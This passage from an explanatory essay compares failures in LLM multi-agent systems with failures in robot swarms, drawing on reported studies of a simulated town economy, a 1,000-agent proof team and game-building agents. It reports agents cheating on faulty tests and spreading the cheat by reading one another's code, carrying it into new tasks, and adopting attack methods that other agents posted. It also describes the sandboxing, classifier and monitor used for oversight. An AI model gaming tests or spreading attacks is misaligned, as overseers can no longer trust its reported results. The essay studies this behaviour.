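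A reader of the robot cases could have predicted some cheating, since a faulty test rewards the wrong thing just as a faulty fitness function does, but not how it spread. In artificial evolution, a trick becomes common because the controllers that use it leave more offspring. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, and an agent could pick up a trick just by reading another agent's code. The closest robot equivalent would be a swarm whose members pass their controllers to one another, which none of the seven cases involved.

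Harmful methods have also spread outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 incident in which agents on a shared message board adopted attack methods that other agents had posted.

### A town where money stopped moving

A group of agents can also get little done even when none of them cheats or blocks another. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) put 100 LLM agents in a simulated town based on a district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks and used the model Qwen3.8-27B.

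Money entered the town but hardly circulated. When the researchers raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, businesses took in 4.6 times as much money, but wages did not detectably change and owners repriced only 0.3% of the items on their menus. In another test, 20 agents each received 5,000 rupees. Almost two weeks later they still held 96.7% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

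It is debatable whether this counts as a failure, because the researchers did not give the town a goal and prices changed only when an owner chose to change them, which happened about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. The agents' invitations to talk are a clearer case. With two different families of model, between 94% and 97% of these invitations failed, compared with about 4% of economic actions, and the agents kept sending them. In Coppola and colleagues' foraging task, the robots at the nest were stuck because each waited for the others to act. The town's owners may have been similarly passive, but the experiment does not show that they were waiting for anyone.

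The accounting is unusually careful, since every rupee is traceable in every run. But the comparisons between conditions rest on only nine runs each, not the 30 the researchers had planned. Their longer runs also show that a short test can mislead. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between start and finish. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation was 0.75.

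### How Anthropic ran a team of 1,000

Developers now run much larger teams, but the agents in them are not equals. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

One agent led the team and assigned parts of the proof to 999 helpers. Their instructions listed 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor later reviewed everything the team had done.

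Anthropic had already produced a proof in September 2026, using dozens of agents directed by a researcher over 11 days. The larger team used a third as many tokens, but it had a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so this doesn't show that a larger team is more efficient.

Earlier failures influenced this design. In the first attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a platform that showed which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The database in the later run served a similar purpose, but the agents had to organize it themselves.

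Crowding was another problem. When the agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. This closely resembles interference among robots. Anthropic solved it by giving each agent its own machine.

The task probably mattered more to this team's success than the lead agent did, since appointing a chief executive made little difference to the fantasy games. A mathematical proof divides into statements that different agents can work on separately, and a computer can check whether each proof is correct. The agents that built the games had no comparable test of whether their work was good.

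### Are LLM agents too different from robots?

Calling all these groups "swarms" hides differences between them. Vaid's networks come close to a swarm in Şahin's sense, because each agent saw only six neighbours. Anthropic's game builders shared a forum that reached everyone, and its team of 1,000 had a leader and a common database. Failures that come from seeing only what is nearby, such as small clusters that never merge, are therefore less likely in Anthropic's two groups. But crowding at a shared resource and identical choices by identical members don't require short-range sensing, so the comparison with robots can still hold for those failures.

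LLM agents can discuss a problem and agree on a rule, while a reactive robot only responds to its sensors. This is one objection to comparing the two, and discussion does help in some cases. Several rounds of it stopped Gemini's deadlocks, and discussion also ended many of the fights over the server and slowed the spread of cheating. But it let sellers fix prices sooner, and it left most of Anthropic's four-member groups with the wrong answer.

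Agents also fail to share information that other agents need. In one of the Berkeley traces, an agent knew that a login required a phone number but did not tell its supervisor, which kept trying the wrong username and never asked. Cemri and colleagues stress that such failures occur even among agents that communicate in ordinary language, so a better message format would not be enough to prevent them. Being able to talk therefore makes some of the failures seen in robot swarms easier to fix, but it also creates failures that the robots can't have.

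Most robot swarms run copies of one controller, much as LLM agents can share weights. Unlike the robots, a language model could use this similarity. An agent that expects its copies to think as it does can predict their choices and deliberately do something else. In DPBench, asking agents to do this prevented most deadlocks. Without such a prompt, copies often act alike even when this hurts them, as they did with the job queue. In this respect they resemble robots, at least when they start from similar instructions.

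Memory is a stronger reason for doubt, because most of the robots described so far react to their current situation, while an LLM agent may carry a long record of earlier work. If agents learned from that record, they could stop repeating a collective mistake. Regmi and colleagues removed their agents' memory and detected no change in any outcome, but they had only six matched pairs of runs in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

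Memory can also prolong a failure. After agents had seen a cheat accepted, Vaid gave them a new problem and an empty file. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. A reactive robot is mostly unaffected by its past once its surroundings change, but the bad example still influenced these agents on the next task.
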